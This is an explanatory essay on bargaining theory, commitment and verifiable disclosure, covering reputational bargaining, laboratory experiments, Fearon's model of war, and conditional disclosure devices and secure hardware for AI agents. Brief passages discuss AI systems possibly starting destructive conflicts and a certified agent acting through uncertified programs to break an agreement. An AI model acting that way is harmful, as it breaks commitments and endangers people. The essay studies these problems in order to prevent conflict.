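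Cryptography can remove the need to trust a mediator. An agent can publish a kind of fingerprint of its program, then attach a short proof to each action showing that the program with that fingerprint produced it. Some of these proofs reveal nothing else about the program, so agents can keep their methods private.

The obstacle in 2023 was the extra computing time. Sun and colleagues reported that such proofs could handle neural networks about as large as GPT-2, a language model from 2019, but made them 10 to 20 times slower to run. Most working systems therefore assumed that participants were honest, but watched for cheating and penalised anyone caught.

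Penalties work badly when cheating occasionally brings a very large gain. Suppose monitors catch a cheat nine times in ten, take its $1 million deposit, and prevent it from gaining anything. The expected penalty is $900,000, so with a one-in-ten chance of escaping, the cheat is deterred only if the gain is below $9 million. Sun and colleagues mention an exploit on a real system that caused a $20 million loss.

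A secure chip can in principle certify what program it is running. The manufacturer builds a secret key into the chip, which uses the key to sign a statement identifying the program it has loaded. B can then check the signature instead of taking A's word. But B must trust the manufacturer and believe that A cannot extract the key from a chip that A holds. A can afford to spend more on extracting the key when the agreement is worth more.

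A chip's signature or a cryptographic proof can identify a program, but B may know exactly which neural network will act and still not know what it will do. Identification is still useful because B can then test a copy, as Alice tested Bobble's system, with some assurance that the real one is the same.

Neither method stops A from acting by other means. A certified program could make an agreement that a second program, or the machine A started last week, breaks. Certification is therefore strongest when the certified program alone controls what is at stake, as when a smart contract holds both parties' money and neither can touch it except through the program. Certification is weaker for a promise not to attack, because A could attack with anything it owns.

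## Bargaining with someone who may or may not be committed

Few bargainers can certify their commitments in this way, so the other side often has to guess whether they are really committed to their demands. A union that says it will never accept less than $2 may mean it, or it may plan to give in after a month on strike. The employer sees the same behaviour in both cases until the union gives in. Apart from hard-to-fake signs of character, the employer's main evidence is how long the union has held out. Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000) builds a theory of bargaining on this uncertainty.

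### Stubborn types and their imitators

In Abreu and Gul's model, each side is either stubborn or flexible, and the other side does not know which. A stubborn party always demands the same share of the prize, accepts any offer of at least that much and rejects anything less. Its inflexibility could come from its character or from a binding move that the other side cannot observe. A flexible party wants as much as it can get, as soon as possible.

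Flexible parties have a reason to imitate stubborn ones. Suppose only stubborn parties ever insisted on 60 out of 100. Anyone facing this demand would conclude that it would never come down, and would accept the remaining 40. But then a flexible party could also get 60 by insisting on it, so stubborn parties would not be the only ones to insist.

A flexible party that proposes a compromise reveals that it is flexible, while the other side might still be stubborn. Myerson showed in 1991 that a party in this position gives in almost at once when offers can follow each other quickly. Proposing a compromise therefore amounts to conceding, and each side only has to decide how long to wait before conceding. Abreu and Gul prove that the order in which the parties make offers hardly matters, as long as both can make them often.

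### How fast each side gives in

Suppose A and B each demand 60 out of 100, so whoever concedes gets 40. Both discount the future at a rate of 0.1 per month, which means a payment loses roughly a tenth of its value for each month it is delayed.

B loses 0.1 × 40 = 4 per month by waiting instead of taking 40 now. But if A concedes in the meantime, B gets 60, which is 20 more. If A concedes at a rate of λ per month, waiting brings B an average gain of 20λ per month. The gain equals the loss when λ is 0.2.

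In equilibrium, A must concede at this rate. If A conceded faster, a flexible B would prefer to keep waiting, and A would have no reason to delay conceding. If A conceded more slowly, B would give in immediately, so A would do better to wait. The same reasoning gives a rate of 0.2 for B.

In general, let A demand a share a of the prize and B a share b, and let r<sub>B</sub> be B's discount rate. Waiting costs B r<sub>B</sub>(1 − a), and a concession by A gains B b − (1 − a). A therefore concedes at the rate

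λ<sub>A</sub> = r<sub>B</sub>(1 − a)/(a + b − 1).

Only flexible parties concede, so a party looks more likely to be stubborn the longer it holds out. With a concession rate of 0.2, the probability that it is stubborn grows by about 22 per cent a month. Suppose B initially puts the probability that A is stubborn at 0.05, and A puts the probability that B is stubborn at 0.01. If both began to wait, B would become certain that A was stubborn after 15 months, but A would need 23 months to become certain about B.

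That cannot be an equilibrium. After 15 months, a flexible B would have no reason to wait and would give in. A flexible A would foresee this and not concede shortly before then. But B was willing to wait only because A might concede, so B would give in earlier, and the same argument would then apply to the earlier date. The two probabilities must therefore reach 1 at the same moment, and B can make up the difference only at the start.

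B makes up the difference by conceding at once with probability 0.8. The remaining 0.2 consists of 0.01 for a stubborn B and 0.19 for a flexible B that holds out. If B holds out, A thinks B is stubborn with probability 0.01/0.2 = 0.05, the same probability that B assigns to A being stubborn.

After that, each flexible side is indifferent between conceding and waiting, so each expects 40. At the start, a flexible A expects 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 40 = 56, and a flexible B expects 40.

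### Why a small difference in reputation matters so much

A's *reputation* here is the probability B assigns to A being stubborn. A's reputation is 5 per cent and B's is 1 per cent. Each is almost certainly flexible, but A can expect 16 more than B. The table shows what happens when B's reputation changes and A's stays at 5 per cent.

| B's reputation | Chance that B concedes at once | Flexible A expects | Flexible B expects | Lost through delay |
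|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 40 | 40 | 20 |
| 4% | 20% | 44 | 40 | 16 |
| 2.5% | 50% | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| 1% | 80% | 56 | 40 | 4 |
| 0.1% | 98% | 59.6 | 40 | 0.4 |

When both sides concede at the same rate, the weaker side gives in at once with probability 1 minus the ratio of its reputation to the stronger side's. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) uses this formula as its benchmark. The probability depends only on the ratio, so if the reputations were 0.05 per cent and 0.01 per cent, B would still concede at once with probability 0.8. Reputations grow in proportion to their size, which means that a party that starts with a fifth of the other's reputation is always eight months behind, however small both are.

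B also gains nothing from a stronger reputation for stubbornness until that reputation overtakes A's. Until then, looking more stubborn only makes B less likely to concede at once, which costs A money and causes more delay.

Patience also helps A. If A's discount rate were 0.05 instead of 0.1, B would have to concede only half as fast to keep A waiting. B's reputation would then grow more slowly, so B would be more likely to concede at once. The probability of this would be 0.96, and A's expected payoff would be about 59.

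A can do worse by demanding more. Suppose A demands 70 instead of 60, and B still thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that A is stubborn. B gets only 30 by conceding, so B loses less by waiting and A concedes more slowly. It then takes 30 months instead of 15 for B to become certain that A is stubborn. B concedes at once with probability 0.46, and A's expected payoff is 53.7, compared with 56 from demanding 60.

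### Where the delay comes from

In the main example, B holds out at the start one time in five. If the two sides then reach an agreement, it takes about two and a half months on average and at most 15 months. Once B has held out, each flexible side expects 40, so the delay wastes about 20 of the 100 they are dividing. This is conflict in the sense used so far, because both would be better off splitting the 100 equally at once.

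Very little of the loss comes from disputes that never end, because those require both sides to be stubborn, which happens once in 2,000 cases. Flexible parties do most of the waiting, each hoping that the other will give in first.

This waiting does not disappear as stubborn parties become rarer if both sides have equal reputations and can only demand 60, because both still expect just 40. Abreu and Gul show that it does disappear if there are stubborn parties with many different demands, so that flexible parties can choose which to imitate. Suppose A demands 50, B demands 60 and they have equal reputations. B then concedes at once with probability 0.60 if the reputations are 1 per cent, and with probability 0.94 if they are one in a million. The greedier side builds its reputation more slowly, and it has more to build when reputations start lower.

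Flexible parties therefore moderate their demands when stubbornness is very rare. As its probability approaches zero, they agree almost immediately and divide the prize in inverse proportion to their discount rates, so two equally patient parties get half each.

This prediction depends on what the parties do not know. In *Reputational Bargaining and Inefficient Technology Adoption* (Pei and Vairo, 2023), a buyer does not know whether a seller's production cost is high or low. If the buyer offers a price between the two costs, a high-cost seller would lose money by accepting, so it can hold out without needing a reputation. When the costs are far enough apart and a low cost is likely enough, the buyer makes such an offer, and long delays remain even when stubborn types are extremely rare.

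The prediction also depends on stubborn parties having fixed demands. *Optimally Stubborn* (Sanktjohanser, 2025) lets them choose which demand to insist on. When stubborn parties are rare, any feasible payoff can occur in equilibrium, so the theory no longer predicts how the prize will be divided. When they are common, agreement comes either immediately or after a long delay.

Real bargainers often delay. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser cite data from eBay's Best Offer system, where only about a third of negotiations end in immediate agreement and many end with no deal. This fits the theory, but buyers and sellers who don't know each other's valuations could produce the same pattern.

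### What visible types would change

Suppose A and B could each see whether the other was stubborn. Two flexible parties could no longer gain by pretending to be stubborn. In Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model of bargaining without hidden types, two equally patient parties who can make offers equally often immediately split the prize almost evenly. A flexible party facing a stubborn one would immediately accept 40. Two stubborn parties would still never agree.

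With the reputations from the main example, the expected payoffs are:

| | Types hidden | Types visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Flexible A** | 56 | 49.9 |
| **Stubborn A** | 55.9 | 59.4 |
| **Flexible B** | 40 | 49.5 |
| **Stubborn B** | 39.6 | 57 |

Only the flexible A loses, because it can no longer gain by passing for stubborn, as the ordinary A gained by passing for proud in the earlier example. The stubborn types gain because they no longer have to wait months to prove they are stubborn.

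If B learned that A was flexible but A still could not tell whether B was, Myerson's result would apply and A would have to accept 40 at once. A flexible A would therefore lose 16 by revealing its type alone, but only about 6 if B revealed its type too.

### One reputation in several disputes

A party that bargains with several others may not be able to seem stubborn to one and flexible to another. In Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser's model, a central party has a separate dispute with each of two opponents. It is either stubborn in both disputes or flexible in both, and everyone sees every concession. A government negotiating with two groups of creditors is in a similar position.

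If the government has at least as strong a reputation as both creditors, each dispute goes as it would if it were the only one. If the government's reputation lies between theirs, the government and the stronger creditor both do worse than in separate disputes, and the weaker creditor does better. The government's loss does not shrink to zero even when all three reputations become very small.

At first, the stronger creditor can wait while the government bargains with the weaker one. Conceding to the weaker creditor would reveal that the government is flexible, so it would have to give in to the stronger one as well. Because the government loses so much by conceding, the weaker creditor has to concede quickly to keep the government indifferent between waiting and giving in. His reputation therefore grows faster while he holds out, and he no longer needs to concede so often at the start. The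 government may have to make the immediate concession instead. The effect is larger when the government has more at stake with the stronger creditor.

A reputation for keeping one's word is more adaptable than a reputation for one fixed demand. *A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) considers a firm whose production costs vary and whose customers each buy once. Selling high quality to a trusting customer earns the firm 1 when costs are low and loses it 1 when they are high. If costs are low three quarters of the time, a firm that always provides high quality earns 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 on average. If customers trust the firm to keep its announcements, it can choose to promise high quality only when costs are low, and it earns 0.75 on average.

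An honest firm can still earn nothing if customers believe that only dishonest firms promise high quality, because it then stops making that promise. Fudenberg and colleagues show that a sufficiently patient firm avoids this outcome if there is always a small chance that only one level of quality is possible. Honest firms then sometimes have to announce high quality, so customers can no longer be too suspicious of that promise, and every promise the firm keeps improves its reputation.

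### Experiments with stubborn robots

In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) tested Abreu and Gul's theory in the laboratory. Two participants each claimed a share of a prize, and if the claims were incompatible, they repeatedly chose between insisting and giving in. In some sessions, participants could also meet computer players that always insisted on a fixed, high demand.

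Some participants imitated the computers' demand, as the theory predicts. Others gave way from the start, and some of them claimed only a third of the prize. But people made aggressive demands more often, and their conflicts lasted longer, than in the theory's equilibrium.

Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested what happens when bargainers can walk away. Their 392 participants took turns making offers over a prize that shrank by 10 per cent each round. In some sessions, everyone knew they had a one-in-four chance of facing a robot that would never accept less than 70 per cent. In some sessions, either side could end the bargaining, which gave each a third of what was left of the prize.

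The option to walk away should make it pointless to imitate the robot. Someone who concedes to a demand of 70 per cent gets only 30 per cent, so a flexible person who thinks the demand is final will walk away and take a third. An imitator will therefore get a third at most and would do better to make a reasonable offer. The table shows how people behaved towards each other after three practice games.

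| | First demands above two thirds | Average delay in rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Robots, no way out** | about 45% | 1.6 |
| **Robots, can walk away** | 13% | 0.3 |
| **No robots, no way out** | 11% | about 1 |
| **No robots, can walk away** | 10% | about 0.3 |

When robots were present, the chance to walk away cut the frequency of aggressive demands by about 32 percentage points. Heggedal and colleagues estimate that 10 to 13 per cent of the participants were stubborn themselves, because they kept making demands that almost always drove the other side away. Roughly another third imitated the robots when doing so could benefit them.

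In sessions without robots, there is no sign that flexible people imitated the stubborn participants, although they could have. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that this was because participants had no shared idea of what a stubborn person would demand, but the researchers did not measure beliefs directly. When participants learned after each game whether they had faced a robot or a person, the share demanding 70 per cent changed by less than one percentage point. This suggests that people were not imitating the robots mainly because it let them hide their greed.

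The theory is hard to apply outside the laboratory because the calculation for A and B requires each to know both reputations and to know that the other knows them. The experimenters supplied that knowledge by announcing the number of robots and what the robots would demand, but nobody makes such an announcement to a union and an employer.

The ability to walk away did not save money overall. People agreed sooner, but they also walked away from many offers worth more than a third, apparently because they found them unfair. With robots present, 11 per cent of the prize was lost on average, but only 2 per cent in games that ended in agreement.

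*Commitment in Sequential Bargaining* (Chlaß and Miettinen, 2025) reports an experiment in which commitments were visible. Two people divided 12 euros, and the one receiving the offer could first announce a minimum that the computer then enforced. In theory, a purely selfish responder would demand 10, because the proposer would get only 2 if bargaining failed. Most responders demanded about half the money, perhaps because people cared about fairness. In the later rounds, almost none of the money was lost, while an ordinary Ultimatum Game still produced costly rejections.

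### Hidden commitment power

In reputational bargaining, a flexible party can benefit if the other side believes there is a small chance that it is committed. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, finds no such benefit in a model of promises. One party offers a contract, the other side acts, and the first party then decides whether to honour the contract. Some types of party are more tempted than others to break it, but the other side cannot see which type it faces. Li proves that every type gets only what the least trustworthy type would get if its type were known.

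In Li's main example, a firm borrows from an investor. Investing i million dollars costs the investor i + i²/2 million and brings the firm 2i million. The firm promises to repay the loan with interest. If it breaks the promise, a court seizes its assets and gives them to the investor, so a firm with valuable assets has more reason to repay.

Suppose a strong firm has assets worth $1 million and a weak firm has $100,000. If the investor could tell them apart, the strong firm would offer 50 per cent interest, receive $500,000 and gain $250,000. The weak firm could not credibly promise so much, so it would offer about 9 per cent, receive about $92,000 and gain about $83,000.

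If the investor could not tell a strong firm from a weak one, the weak firm would copy the strong firm's offer and then default. Suppose both offer 50 per cent, and the investor thinks each firm has a 0.8 probability of being strong. The investor lends $200,000. The strong firm repays and gains $100,000, while the weak firm defaults and gains $300,000. Both gain more than the $83,000 a weak firm would get if the investor recognised it.

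This arrangement fails if the investor thinks carefully about unexpected offers. Suppose a firm offers slightly less than 20 per cent. Even an investor who was sure of repayment would lend slightly less than $200,000, so a weak firm would lose by making this offer. A strong firm would gain about $160,000 if the investor trusted it. The investor should therefore conclude that the firm is strong and lend the money, which gives strong firms a reason to abandon the 50 per cent offer.

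The new offer cannot last either. Once strong firms make it regularly, a weak firm that does anything else reveals that it is weak and gets at most $83,000, so it copies the new offer and defaults. The only stable outcome is for both firms to offer about 9 per cent and repay. The strong firm then gains $167,000 less than it would if the investor could see its assets. The result would be the same if 99.9 per cent of firms were strong.

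The investor's reasoning follows the *Intuitive Criterion*, a rule the economists In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed in 1987. After an unexpected offer, the investor rules out any type that would be sure to lose by making the offer, as long as some other type might gain. Li's theorem depends on this rule. Without the rule, the 50 per cent arrangement is an equilibrium, and in this example both firms and the investor prefer it to the outcome the rule selects.

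The theorem also needs several assumptions about the contract:

- The party making the promise always wants the other side to do more, but is more tempted to break the promise the more the other side does.
- The other side gains less from doing more if the promise will be broken.
- Stronger incentives cost more to honour, but the terms of a broken contract no longer affect what anyone pays.
- Types differ only in how attractive it is to break the contract.
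- Whenever one party is indifferent between a kept and a broken promise, so is the other.

The last assumption holds when default only moves money between the parties. Li extends the result to defaults that also waste money, such as when a government agency pays a fine that does not compensate its supplier, provided the supplier does not randomise.

Several differences explain why hidden commitment helps in Abreu and Gul's theory but not in Li's. Abreu and Gul's stubborn types make the same demand whatever happens, so they never try to distinguish themselves from their imitators. Li's strong firm chooses its offer strategically, and its attempt to distinguish itself destroys an arrangement that had benefited both types. Bargainers in Abreu and Gul's model can also build a reputation by waiting, while Li's firm makes only one offer. Earlier research on contracts in repeated relationships found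 that private information about commitment does affect the terms. Li suggests that the repeated dealings, or the way those studies chose among equilibria, may explain why their results differ from Li's.

A strong firm in Li's model benefits only if investors can rule out the weakest firms. Convincing them that most firms like it are strong does not help. If a credit rating covers firms with assets from $100,000 to $1 million, every firm in that band borrows on the terms of a firm with $100,000. A rating that guaranteed assets of at least $750,000 would let the strong firm offer 50 per cent again and gain the full $250,000.

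## Disclosing private information without being exploited

Credit ratings can show investors how strong a firm is, but governments have no comparable rating of each other's armies. Fearon argues that uncertainty about strength can cause a war even when both sides are rational and would keep any agreement they made.

### How uncertainty about strength causes war

Suppose A and B again contest a prize of 100, and fighting costs each side 10. A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. A weak B wins with probability 0.5, so fighting is worth 40 to it. A strong B wins with probability 0.8, so fighting is worth 70 to it. Only B knows its type.

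If A offers 70, both types of B accept and A keeps 30. If A offers 40, a weak B accepts and A keeps 60, but a strong B fights, which leaves A with 0.2 × 100 − 10 = 10. If s is the probability that B is strong, A's average payoff from offering 40 is 60(1 − s) + 10s = 60 − 50s. This is more than 30 when s is below 0.6. If s is 0.3, for example, A offers 40 and expects a payoff of 45, and war breaks out three times in ten.

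In Fearon's model, A takes this risk knowingly. A larger demand brings A more if B gives in but makes war more likely, and A's best demand usually carries some risk of war unless its own costs of fighting are large. A can also choose to risk war when it knows B's chance of winning but not how much B minds the costs. Fearon therefore rejects the historian Geoffrey Blainey's suggestion that wars require a disagreement about relative strength.

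Two rational parties with the same evidence should reach the same estimate, so if they disagree, one must know something the other does not. Since both could gain from avoiding a war, it is puzzling that they don't share what they know.

### Why B's word is not enough

If A offered 70 to any B that claimed to be strong, a weak B would gain 30 by making the same claim, so A learns nothing from the claim. Fearon proves that in his model, unless A chooses among its demands at random, A makes the same demand whatever B announces, so talking leaves the risk of war unchanged.

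Fearon finds this problem in the crisis of July 1914. Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador on 21 July that his country would not accept military action against Serbia. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Such warnings had little effect in Berlin because Russia had reason to give them even if it was bluffing. The German chancellor was hiding how strongly Germany supported Austria, so he avoided asking Britain directly what it would do. Fearon suggests this may be why the British foreign secretary did not see the need for a stronger warning until 29 July.

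B can make its message more convincing with a costly signal, such as mobilising troops or signing an alliance. But the signals a weak B is least willing to copy often create a real risk of war. Some states fight partly to show how strong they are.

A strong state may also have reason to hide its strength. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at one half if it attacked immediately. Japan had better intelligence about Russian forces and knew more about its own army's recent reforms. Russia would not have believed a mere claim to these advantages, and explaining how Japan planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

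### A limit on every bargaining procedure

There is a limit to how far A and B can avoid the problem by using a better procedure, such as several rounds of offers or a mediator who hears both sides in private. *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (Myerson and Satterthwaite, 1983) proves this for a seller and a buyer who each know only what an object is worth to them. The two values are independent, each can fall anywhere in a known range, and the ranges overlap. If no outsider puts in money and each side expects not to lose by taking part, no procedure can ensure that the object changes hands whenever the buyer values it more.

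The proof relies on a simplification called the *revelation principle*. A mediator could ask both sides for their values and then act for each side as it would have acted in the original procedure. If either side could gain by lying to the mediator, the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium. The proof therefore has to cover only procedures that are *incentive compatible*, meaning that each side does best to be honest if the other is.

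Getting both sides to report their values honestly is expensive. Suppose the object is worth 40 to the seller and 60 to the buyer. The buyer has a reason to understate his value if this lowers the price. The mediator can remove that reason by charging him 40, the lowest value he could have reported and still received the object. For the same reason, the mediator must pay the seller 60, the highest value the seller could have reported and still sold it. Each side then receives the whole gain of 20, and the mediator has to cover the difference of 20 between the two payments.

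If the buyer's and seller's values are each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, the possible gains from trade average 1/6. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that an outsider would have to contribute at least 1/6 to make every worthwhile trade happen. Without this subsidy, the best procedure transfers the object only if the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. The gains from those trades average 9/64, or about 84 per cent of the possible gains.

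In a simple bargaining game, both sides name a price, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the price halfway between the two. In equilibrium, a seller who values the good at 0.4 asks for about 0.52 and a buyer who values it at 0.6 offers about 0.48, so they fail to trade although both could have gained. Only 9 in 16 worthwhile trades take place, but the ones that fail would have produced the smallest gains.

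The loss can be larger when the buyer's and seller's values follow a different distribution. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2026) proved in *Second-Best Bilateral Trade is 1/2 Efficient* that the best procedure always secures at least half of the possible gains, and that no higher guarantee holds for every case. More skilful bargaining cannot remove this limit. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), even the strongest AI bargainers left some gains unrealised.

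The theorem depends on its assumptions. If the seller's value can only be 1 or 4 and the buyer's only 0 or 3, a fixed price of 2 produces every worthwhile trade.

The war example has only two types, so the theorem does not apply to it directly, but similar reasoning does. A procedure that always prevented war would have to give both types of B the same share, or the type with the smaller share would claim to be the other. A strong B needs at least 70, which leaves A with at most 30. When s is 0.3, A can get 0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 10 = 31 by fighting without making any offer, so no procedure that relies on B's word can rule out war here.

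### When everyone reveals everything

B may be able to offer *verifiable disclosure*, which reveals private information in a form that B cannot fake. B can then stay silent but cannot lie. In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that this alone often leads B to reveal all its private information, a result called *unravelling*.

Suppose fighting is worth 40, 50, 60 or 70 to B, each equally likely. A offers B what A thinks fighting is worth to B on average, plus 10, which is half of what the two sides together save by not fighting.

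1. If nobody discloses, A's estimate is 55 and it offers 65. The strongest B would get 80 by proving its strength, so it does.
2. A silent B is now worth 50 on average, so A offers 60. A B for which fighting is worth 60 would get 70 with proof, so it discloses too.
3. A now offers a silent B only 55, and a B for which fighting is worth 50 can get 60 with proof.
4. Only the weakest B is still silent, and its silence tells A what it is.

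Nobody forces B to disclose. Each type discloses to avoid being taken for the weaker ones.

Unravelling can stop if disclosure is expensive. If proof costs 12, a B for which fighting is worth 50 stays silent, because it would get only 48 by disclosing and 50 even if A took it for the weakest type. A cost of 8 would still allow full disclosure, because this B would get 52. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) shows more generally that full disclosure by company managers remains possible as long as no manager would do worse by paying for it than by having investors believe the worst. Other outcomes are possible too. At a cost of 8, the two weakest types could both stay silent, since A would then offer them 55.

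A also learns less from silence if some parties cannot prove anything. Suppose half of all Bs, regardless of strength, have no evidence. If the two strongest types disclose whenever they can, A offers a silent B about 62. If fighting is worth 50 to B, it would get only 60 by proving this, so it stays silent even if it has evidence.

The informed side may also want to keep some information private. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) studies cases where a party whose type is known gets no more than its fallback. In the first war example, A would offer a known weak B only 40 and a known strong B only 70. If 70 per cent of Bs are strong and none can prove it, A offers everyone 70. If they can prove it and A takes silence as a sign of weakness, a weak B gets only 40, and the average for all Bs falls from 70 to 61. The paper finds that being able to disclose evidence can leave a party worse off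 in some equilibria. In the party's best equilibrium, though, it does about as well as if it could commit beforehand to a rule for what to reveal.

### Evidence that shows too much

Evidence of strength, like Japan's war plans, may also reveal something an opponent can use. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of a country with a weak point in one of two places. Its opponent wants to launch a sneak attack there but does not know which place is weak. Inspectors assessing the country's army would also find the weak point.

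Suppose A gains 10 and B loses 15 if A attacks the right place, while A loses 20 if it attacks the wrong place. If A has to guess, it loses 5 on average by attacking, so it does not attack. An inspection would show A the right place, and A would then attack whether or not the two sides had settled. A strong B that allowed the inspection and then accepted 72 would end up with 57. Fighting without an inspection is worth 70 to B, so B refuses the inspection, and A goes back to offering 40 and risking war.

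Clifton points out in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* that the unravelling argument would work again if B could prove its strength without revealing the weak point, but that it may be difficult to limit a disclosure in this way. Arms control faces the same difficulty. An article in War on the Rocks about a possible agreement between the United States and China on training AI systems argues that every additional measure of assurance may expose strategically valuable information. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, is more hopeful that new tools could check compliance without exposing secrets.

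B would also have less to fear if A could commit in advance to how it would use the evidence. Such a commitment does not always help the receiver of the evidence, and *The (No) Value of Commitment* (Hancart, 2025) gives a condition under which it adds nothing. The paper also describes a case where it helps. One type of agent can prove what it is, but stays silent because the receiver would respond to the proof with the action that is worst for this agent. If the receiver commits to a moderate action after proof and to a gamble between good and bad actions after silence, the agent is willing to reveal itself, and the receiver gains.

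### Disclosure that depends on the other side's commitment

DiGiovanni and Clifton combine verifiable disclosure with the conditional commitments of program equilibrium. Each side submits a *conditional disclosure device*, a binding procedure that reads the other side's device and then decides whether to disclose its owner's type and what to do. In the war example, A and B could agree on a pair of devices that work as follows:

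- If the other side has submitted the agreed device, B's device reveals both its strength and its weak point. A's device then gives a weak B 42 or a strong B 72, and leaves the weak point alone.
- If the other side has submitted anything else, the device reveals nothing and fights.

The table compares the results with those of the earlier arrangements when three Bs in ten are strong.

| | A | Weak B | Strong B | Risk of war |
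|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A makes one offer** | 45 | 40 | 70 | 30% |
| **Commitments without proof, least possible war** | 31 | 68 | 70 | 2% |
| **Conditional disclosure, one possible agreement** | 49 | 42 | 72 | 0% |

With conditional disclosure, A and both types of B do better than when A makes a single offer, because they share the 6 that war would have wasted on average.

DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome that is *interim individually rational*. This means that every type of every party gets at least what it could secure, knowing only its own type, if the others tried to keep its payoff as low as possible. No equilibrium can give a party less than this. The proof for the example runs as follows:

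1. If both sides submit the agreed devices, each device has the information it needs to carry out the agreement.
2. Suppose A submits something else. B's device detects this, reveals nothing and fights.
3. A still does not know B's strength or weak point, so the most it can get is 31.
4. The agreement gives A 49, so A does not deviate.
5. If B submits something else, A's device fights. A weak B then gets 40 instead of 42, and a strong B gets 70 instead of 72.

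The third step requires that a deviator learn nothing. If B's device revealed everything before checking A's, A could fight and also attack the weak point, for a payoff of 41. A would then reject any agreement worth less than 41 to it. In 2012, Michael Peters and Balázs Szentes proposed devices that disclose unconditionally. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that these devices support fewer outcomes for this reason.

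### Why the temptation to lie no longer matters

Forges (2013), in *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment*, had already studied conditional commitments between parties with private information, but without verifiable disclosure. In that setting, equilibrium outcomes must also be incentive compatible. The agreement in the example is not, since a weak B would gain 30 by pretending to be strong.

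Commitments can make war much rarer even without proof of B's strength. Suppose a B that claims to be strong has to fight one time in fifteen and otherwise gets 70, while a B that admits to being weak gets 68. A weak B that lied would also get 68 on average, so it has no reason to lie. War breaks out in only 2 per cent of cases. Making it any rarer would leave A with less than the 31 it can get by fighting, so A would refuse.

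With conditional disclosure, a weak B would still like A to treat it as strong, but it cannot make A do so. A's device gives 72 only to a B that has proved its strength, and it fights if B submits a device that hides its type. DiGiovanni and Clifton can therefore drop incentive compatibility as a condition. This also removes the obstacle in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, so a buyer and seller who can prove their values on these terms can complete every worthwhile trade.

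### What the theorem assumes

Like Tennenholtz's exact-match program, the agreed devices have the weakness that they recognise only each other. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also give a version for computer programs, which builds on Oesterheld's simulating program. Each program discloses and cooperates if simulations show that the others do the same. Like Oesterheld's program, each one sometimes skips the simulations and cooperates anyway, in this case also disclosing. The programs share random numbers so that they all skip the simulations at the same time.

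A deviator can exploit programs when they skip the check. If they skip it with probability e and the highest payoff in the game is u, the deviator gains at most u(1/(1 − e)² − 1). When u is 100, this limit is about 2 if e is 0.01 and about 23 if e is 0.1.

Letting another party read one's program may expose private information it contains. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping this information in a separate module that the other side cannot read. They also suggest that AI agents could put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what the devices allow. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would delete its contents. A and B would still need to know that the devices in the box control what happens outside it, including any sneak attack.

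Verifiable disclosure may be impossible. B can let A count its tanks, but proving how long its population would support a war is harder. Clifton suggests that for very complex AI systems, the only way to learn how willing they are to fight may be to run expensive simulations of what they would do. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* argues that information failures are especially likely between AI systems and people, partly because AI capabilities are hard to measure.

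Some of these difficulties may be temporary. DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency and commitment ability that their theorem requires. Clifton worries that AI systems might become able to start destructive conflicts before they can build successors that others can inspect.

The theorem also relies on Harsanyi's assumption that everyone agrees on how likely each type is. If A thought only one B in ten was strong, it would expect 37 from fighting instead of 31 and might reject an agreement that B considered generous. And the theorem doesn't determine which agreement the two sides reach. Giving a weak B 50 and a strong B 80 would also keep the peace, but A would prefer to give them 42 and 72.

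### Delegates that inspect a secret and forget it

Inventors face a problem similar to that of the country with the weak point. An investor wants to see an idea before paying for it, but can then use it without paying. Economists call this Arrow's disclosure paradox. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) proposes a solution that uses AI agents and secure hardware. Such hardware can certify the program it runs and keep data hidden even from the computer's owner.

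The inventor and the investor each send an agent into the hardware. The inventor's agent reveals the idea, and the two agents bargain over a price. If they agree, the hardware releases the idea to the investor and the payment to the inventor. Otherwise it deletes everything. Suppose the idea would earn $1 million with the investor's help and $400,000 without it. If the agents split the gain equally, the price is $700,000 and each side gains $300,000. Without the hardware, the inventor would reveal nothing and there would be no deal.

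The arrangement is safe only if the secret is worth less than the cost of breaking in. Stephenson and colleagues propose dividing the secret among several hardware providers, so that a certain number of them would have to collude to read it. Suppose each provider that breaks in has an even chance of leaving evidence, and any evidence costs every colluder $1 million. By their formula, a single provider can be trusted with a secret worth up to $1 million. If three would have to collude, the limit rises to $21 million. The formula assumes that the chances of detection are independent, so the $21 million limit would be too high if one flaw let all three break in unnoticed.

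The agents may also make mistakes. The investor can limit the damage by giving its agent a fixed budget, and the inventor's agent can reject offers that are too low. In one of the paper's calculations, where the best possible idea is worth 1, the investor stops gaining once payment errors reach 0.4 without a budget limit, or 0.6 with one.

A cryptographic proof could reveal selected facts about an idea and nothing else, but the buyer has to know which facts to ask for. In the paper's example, a buyer who expects a forklift receives proof that his purchase can lift 10,000 pounds, then discovers he has bought an elephant. A single fact can also be a valuable secret. During the Second World War, merely confirming that a controlled nuclear chain reaction was possible would have helped rival programmes. Selective proof looks more promising in the war example, where A only needs to know B's chance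 of winning, but it would still require trustworthy data about B's army.

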